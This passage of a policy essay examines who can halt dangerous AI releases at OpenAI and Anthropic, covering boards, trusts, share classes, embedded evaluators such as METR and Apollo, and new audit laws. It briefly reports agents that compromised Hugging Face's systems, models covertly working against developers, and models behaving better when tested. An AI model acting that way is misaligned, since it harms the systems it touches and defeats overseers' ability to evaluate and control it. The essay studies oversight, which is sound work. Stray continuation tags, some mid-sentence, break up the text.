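There appears to be no public evidence that the committee has ever ordered a halt. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. This secrecy probably weakens the committee. The FDA gained new powers after the public learned what Frances Kelsey had done, but if Kolter's committee quietly stopped a dangerous model, outsiders would credit Altman. Aprill complains more broadly that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when the law requires it to publish so little.

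Refusing to release a model also cannot prevent harm that the model causes before release. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were running in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations. The committee can still demand better procedures for such work.

### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The prospectus it filed in October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the votes work.

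| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, and the founders | General shareholder matters, with at most 49.9 per cent of the vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1 per cent of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
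| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' single Class F share decides nearly every general vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Four of the seven founders can cast all of its votes. If no majority agrees, the votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and the founders can also give it up ten years after the listing. Anthropic warns that until then, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

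The trust's power over Anthropic's board has grown in stages. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Trust appointees became a majority of the enlarged board in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The other trust appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Jay Kreps, who resigned in May.

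At the end of October Kreps's seat was still empty, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. The others were Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, its president, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's account of the company's documents, reports that under the charter in force earlier that month, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For those months, the trustees' failure to fill the seat gave management the advantage in any dispute that split the board evenly.

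### Who at Anthropic can stop a dangerous release?

Anthropic's trust can block important decisions only indirectly, though Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it simply as able to block them. Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out. The trustees must receive advance notice of certain major actions, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. If they object, they have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them.

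KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee in October. The trust, not the founders, chose both men for the board, which should make it easier for them to oppose management. Narasimhan also runs a company that needs regulators' approval before it can sell a drug, though neither man is an AI specialist.

The committee's powers are less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board over a dangerous model. Managers answer to the board, so it could presumably order them to hold a model back. But a director who wanted this would first have to learn of the problem and then win a majority. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has a stated right to call a halt.

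### An employee vote on one director

Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that employees will receive the Class E shares, which carry limited voting rights. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an account of a TechCrunch report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the most important of these rights, a vote on some decisions about the "designated" director, who is one of the trust's four directors. When the trust picks that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote.

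The trust can therefore be sure of only three of the seven seats, and the founders elect another three. If the trust and the founders disagree about the designated director, the employees may decide who has a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, concludes in his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's decisions. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but it makes an exception when another party controls a company's board. Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, so the trust's own power allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

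Suppose the trustees wanted a new chief executive and the designated director would not vote for one. They could try to remove that director, but the nominating committee could send the question to the staff. If Anthropic's employees were as loyal to Dario Amodei as OpenAI's were to Altman, the director would stay and the trustees would be one vote short of replacing Amodei.

This gives insiders more power, but within limits. Employees cannot call the vote themselves, and they have no say over the trust's other three directors or over a director whom the trust accuses of misconduct. Because they vote only on the director and not on the board's decisions, they could not use this clause to overrule the trust's four directors if all four had already agreed to stop a release.

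There is a good argument for giving employees a formal vote. A vote, especially a secret one, could measure their opinion more accurately than the open letter at OpenAI did, and trustees who won it could cite the result if anyone called their choice illegitimate. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, so staff might support trustees who chose a stricter director than the founders wanted.

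But most employees presumably own shares in the company, and a director who favours delaying products could cost them a lot of money. The vote also doesn't stop them from leaving. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but both run large AI laboratories and data centres, so employees who rebelled would have somewhere to go. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, but it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff when they threatened to leave.

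### The trustees' credentials

The trust has five seats, and its members choose their own successors. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Another member, Richard Fontaine, heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, followed in October, which left one seat empty.

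In Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Shah praised his "expertise, independence, and sound judgment". When Stubbs joined, Daniela Amodei said he had followed the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). These are sensible qualities to look for in an overseer. Bernanke has also run an institution that often had to make unpopular decisions under pressure, which is closer to an overseer's job than most scientific careers are.

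Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four trustees became known for work in it. Christiano did, and he now helps oversee OpenAI instead. An Anthropic engineer could fairly ask what qualifies the trustees to judge the company's safety work.

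The trustees' lack of specialist knowledge matters less when they choose directors than it would if they had to judge a model's safety tests. To choose a director, they need to recognise someone who will ask hard questions and won't be swayed by charm. But the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on AI's risks, and they may depend on those same leaders to explain the technology.

### Their independence and secrecy

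Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, which gives them a clear advantage over OpenAI's foundation. They also do not need the founders' approval to stay in office. However, Frazier notes that the founders helped select the original trustees, who then chose their successors. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

One trustee's move to Anthropic shows how the separation can weaken. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he had been lenient with Anthropic in the hope of a job. But the Chinese and American research on directors suggests that their behaviour depends partly on who can offer them their next position, and other trustees now know that Anthropic might offer them one.

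Anthropic's trustees advise the company's managers and may also overrule them. Bernanke will also contribute to its economic research. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive tells friendly advisers more than he tells people who may overrule him. Advising gives the trustees a reason to meet with managers and probably helps them learn about the company, but it may also make them reluctant to damage a working relationship by removing a director.

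Before the prospectus appeared, critics mostly complained about secrecy. The trust agreement was private, and so was a separate voting agreement that might oblige the trust to elect directors in particular ways. The blogger loops argued that Anthropic should publish both because the public has an interest in knowing who governs increasingly capable AI. Publication matters for perceived legitimacy as well as accountability, because staff who first learn of a rule when the trustees invoke it may suspect that the trustees are exceeding their authority.

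The prospectus disclosed some of the missing terms, including how the trust could end. Once the founders' special share is gone, the trust would continue until 85 per cent of ordinary shareholders voted to abolish it, or until it chose to withdraw with the board's approval. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, so hostile investors could not replace all the directors they elect in a single year.

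Some critics think such guardians have too much protection. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's old structure with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, whose political stand led seven US states to sell almost $1 billion of pension holdings in its parent company, Unilever. One critic complained that the board's members could do as they liked "no matter how much damage it would inflict on Unilever". The members were hard to remove, but Unilever eventually bypassed their decision by selling the Israeli ice-cream business to a local licensee.

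Investors in Anthropic have similar grounds for complaint, since they bear the cost of a pause and have almost no say in it. But the company told them this before they bought their shares. People outside Anthropic who might suffer from an unsafe model have no vote either, and they never agreed to the arrangement.

### Two designs compared

The two companies' safety bodies have different strengths when it comes to their capacity to act.

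| Part of capacity | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Its chair can observe the company's board | Advance notice of some major actions, and regular contact with leaders as advisers |
| Formal authority | Can halt a release, even of a model that meets company thresholds | Elects and removes four of seven directors, one of them subject to a possible employee vote |
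| Independence | Managers cannot dismiss its members, but many foundation directors also sit on the company's board | Trustees have no financial stake and choose their successors, but one left to become an executive |
| Time | Can act shortly before a launch | Replacing directors may take longer than a launch |
| Will | No public record of a halt | No public record of removing a director |

OpenAI's committee is better placed than Anthropic's trust to deal with a single dangerous model, if it finds out in time. The trust is better able to deal with a chief executive it has lost confidence in, because it can change the board that employs him. OpenAI's foundation board can also change the company's board, but the two boards overlap, so some directors would have to act against a decision they had helped to make.

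If OpenAI ignored the committee, California's attorney general could cite a signed agreement in court, although a judge might not rule before the launch. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put safety ahead of profit without shareholders successfully suing them. That allows them to stop a release but does not require them to.

So far, Anthropic's trustees have visibly used only their powers to appoint directors and new trustees. Appointing a distinguished person whom the founders also welcome does little to test the trustees' authority. Outsiders have not seen what would happen if the trustees removed a director against the founders' wishes, if the staff voted on the designated seat, or if the trust's directors outvoted Dario Amodei over a release. At OpenAI, the only major power that outsiders have seen a board use is the power to fire the chief executive, and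 that attempt failed in 2023.

In a discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a commenter distinguished governance that is ineffective by design from governance that is ineffective in practice. OpenAI's old board failed in practice, since it had ample authority on paper. The present structures correct some defects in the design, but good rules cannot make people willing to use them when a great deal of money is at stake. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A director who proposed a long delay would be asking Anthropic to give up revenue while it still had to make those payments.

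## What can outside AI evaluators and auditors enforce?

Outside evaluators lose no revenue when a company delays a product, but they have no vote on whether to delay it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in several embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. These evaluators can see material that the public cannot and publish some of their conclusions, but they cannot stop a release.

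### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave the six-person team equipment, workspace and use of internal tools.

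METR had been working at Anthropic since 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that by the end of October, METR's staff had held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which AI companies measure use of their models), which it used mostly to analyse data.

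*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. For METR's first big assessment under this access, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

No law requires Anthropic to host METR. Dario Amodei committed to it in September, and the company could presumably withdraw the commitment, though it would have to explain why.

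### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers in training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months. Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what employees say |
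| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or manipulate | Six weeks. Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publishes findings along the way |

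The fullest public account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

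On 12 September, after Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI's pilots fall short of the pledge, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

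Apollo's and Transluce's pilots with OpenAI are temporary, so OpenAI can stop working with an evaluator that annoys it by letting the pilot expire. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the details are not settled. Chinese independent directors who still needed reappointment dissented less often than those who did not, and an evaluator hoping for a second contract has a similar reason to hold back criticism.

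### Publishing as a penalty

METR cannot fine Anthropic or withhold a licence, but if it publishes a finding that contradicts the company's public statements, investors, customers, legislators and regulators can act on it. Dissenting directors in China had their effect in the same way, through banks and a regulator who read the disclosures. Any penalty therefore depends on readers who care about the finding and have some power to act on it. Publication also works best when the company has made a definite claim that a finding can contradict.

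The prospect of publication can change a company's behaviour beforehand, and counting only public rebukes would miss such changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, and said it expected the company to revise the public report as the updated review anticipated.

Redactions weaken the penalty because readers can no longer judge the evidence. Evaluators have tried to reduce this problem by negotiating the right to describe the restrictions placed on them, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the employee said.

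This works tolerably well when the gaps are small. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. In November, METR had to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers have to take much of such a report on METR's word, so their trust in METR matters much more.

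The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious gap. The Hugging Face incident showed that serious problems can arise before release, so some of the worst may involve models that Transluce cannot discuss in public. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can take disputes about access or redactions there. The committee can halt a release and relies on others for information, so a confidential report to its four directors could easily achieve more than a public one.

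### The dispute over Anthropic's August report

According to Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that calling this roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

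In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that the main evidence was a benchmark index on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got only 1.4 when it used models from all developers.

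METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the total acceleration is a factor of two, simple arithmetic puts AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.8, which would not contradict Anthropic's public statement. METR's case is therefore stronger as a complaint about wording than as proof that the number was wrong. Anthropic shared its doubts with METR but did not disclose them publicly, and nobody without access to the private report could have found that out.

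Anthropic said it made its redactions to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might cause the harm METR is worried about. Keeping that information from competitors also benefits Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. The Associated Press still reported the main finding the same day, in a story carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

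Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. It therefore did not accept that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

METR can claim some of the credit for Anthropic's acknowledgement of the threshold. The timing is suggestive, and after 5 November it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep saying "not yet". But the company already had most of the facts. It had admitted the possibility in its private report, and Amodei had named the acceleration as his first concern in September. METR probably affected when and how Anthropic acknowledged the threshold more than what Anthropic believed, and a company can acknowledge a threshold without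 slowing down. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can be sued. That risk may have influenced Anthropic too, in which case publication succeeded partly because it was backed by a legal penalty.

### Expertise, money and friends

Companies mostly stress technical skill. Anthropic wants evaluators who can assess advanced models and know how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Hugging Face is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic.

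Few people seem to doubt METR's competence, but its independence is more contested. Donations fund METR, but it accepts access and tokens from the companies it studies. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the legal standard for accountants, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

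The comparison with accountants is fair but limited, because few people can examine an advanced model's training, and many of them learned to do it at the same few companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, for example. A rule that excluded everyone with friends or former colleagues in the industry might leave nobody who could do the work. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which restrict moves between evaluator and company and are probably more workable than a ban.

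Money raises different doubts about the other evaluators. Apollo Research has published joint research with OpenAI, so it will judge some methods it helped test. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, which counts in its favour, but Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work.

Kalkar and colleagues complain that independent evaluation now concentrates on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglects ordinary harms, such as a hiring tool that screens out good applicants. They warn of "ideological capture" and want lawmakers, not evaluators, to decide which risks deserve regulation. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which might gain if evaluation broadened, but they have a point about authority, because skill at measuring a danger gives an evaluator no special right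 to decide how much danger is acceptable.

Politicians have said more about the idea of outside checks than about any particular evaluator. Both parties have sponsored bills that would license evaluators. But in November, Amodei proposed a law that would put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies were seeking rules to suit themselves. If that view spreads, the companies' praise for METR could hurt it in Washington. Surveys already suggest that many Republicans distrust experts because of who they are, and more technical credentials would do little to change that.

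### Closer access and the danger of capture

The best argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that testing a finished model comes too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points out that the agents in the Hugging Face incident went wrong long before the final version would have gone to an outside tester. Some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as how it responds when a model behaves worryingly, and an outsider can't learn about those by questioning the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

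The charge of capture starts from the same closeness. Evaluators who share an office with the engineers will come to understand their problems and perhaps sympathise with their excuses, and they will want the company to invite them back. Research on moral seduction suggests that they would not notice the change in themselves. Kalkar and colleagues add that if everybody gets used to evaluation on the companies' terms, lawmakers may come to see it as a service for developers and forget the public.

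Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Both risk growing too friendly with the staff they work with. SE Gyges finds the comparison misleading, and it does leave out that bank supervisors report to an agency with legal power over the bank. A METR employee who finds something alarming at Anthropic can write about it, but only after Anthropic has had a chance to remove the confidential parts.

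Apollo shares some of this concern, warning in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to their findings. On balance the access seems worth having, because METR's discovery about the August report depended on it, but the risk is that politicians will mistake such access for regulation.

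In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) values outside evaluators but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books against accepted rules, but evaluators of this kind of risk have to rely much more on judgment. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence and let other researchers argue about it. Her proposal would reduce the need to trust any single evaluator, but it conflicts with the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions.

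Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but they acknowledge that the top two of their four levels of assurance are not yet feasible. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells auditors to audits that can rule out serious deception by the company. Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from more auditing.

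### Laws that name auditors and laws that require audits

Legislators have begun to recognise outside evaluators in law. Some new laws create a list of approved auditors, such as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and others require companies to be audited. Kalkar and colleagues survey the main measures in the United States.

| Measure | Status | Who can audit | Must companies have an audit? |
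|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed September 2026 | IVOs designated by a state agency | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Qualified independent professionals | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Up to five IVOs chosen by the state | Pilot programme only |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Holders of a voluntary licence | No |
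| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | Yes, large frontier developers, every six months |

California asks organisations seeking designation as independent verification organisations (IVOs) to show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Developers do not have to hire IVOs or auditors, so the designation will matter only if customers, insurers or other governments start to ask for it. Virginia has only authorised a study of whether IVOs would be useful. In Congress, a June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have a federal centre for AI standards license most IVOs that assess advanced models for catastrophic risk.

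Illinois is the only state in the survey that compels audits. This matters for evaluators because a company that falls out with its auditor will still need an audit. But it can presumably look for a more agreeable auditor, as companies do for financial audits. A yearly audit may also be out of date within weeks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use the evaluator examined, and Brundage and colleagues propose that findings lapse once their assumptions no longer hold.

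None of these measures, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, lets an auditor stop a release. They require an examination but don't require anyone to obey the examiner, so a regulator or court would still have to act on what the auditor found.

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they committed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, among other things. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are set. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of meeting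 the accord, which suggests that the word "auditor" can be interpreted broadly.

### Who should pay and choose the auditor?

Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture shows why it matters who pays an evaluator. In September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and it pays for the evaluation directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When it announced the deal, Anthropic conceded that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, and said it was paying because neither source exists yet.

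With a pooled fund, developers would not pay their evaluators directly. Every large developer would pay a fee into the fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue. A separate body would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each company and pay it the same whatever it found. An evaluator that displeased Anthropic would lose nothing, because Anthropic could neither dismiss it nor hire it again. Gujarat's experiment with pollution auditors used much the same method alongside other changes, and false reports fell sharply. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate payment from evaluation, and they treat collecting the money, dividing it and selecting the evaluators as separate questions.

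Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that has inspected the auditors of US listed companies since the Enron scandal. Such a body would help to catch careless work, but listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors under that board, so copying it would not remove the conflict of interest.

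Assigning evaluators centrally has difficulties. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but only a handful of organisations can examine how an advanced model was trained, and some already have ties to several developers. A company might also tell an assigned evaluator less than one it picked itself. Lawmakers could partly solve this by specifying in law what the evaluator is entitled to see, which none of the voluntary agreements does.

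Somebody also has to run the fund. If the companies run it voluntarily, they can let it shrink, as Meta could with its Oversight Board. If a federal department runs it, officials who answer to the president will decide who inspects the country's most valuable companies, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress would struggle to protect those officials from dismissal. A state could run a fund with officials the president can't remove, but the developers would probably challenge it in court or press Congress to override it.
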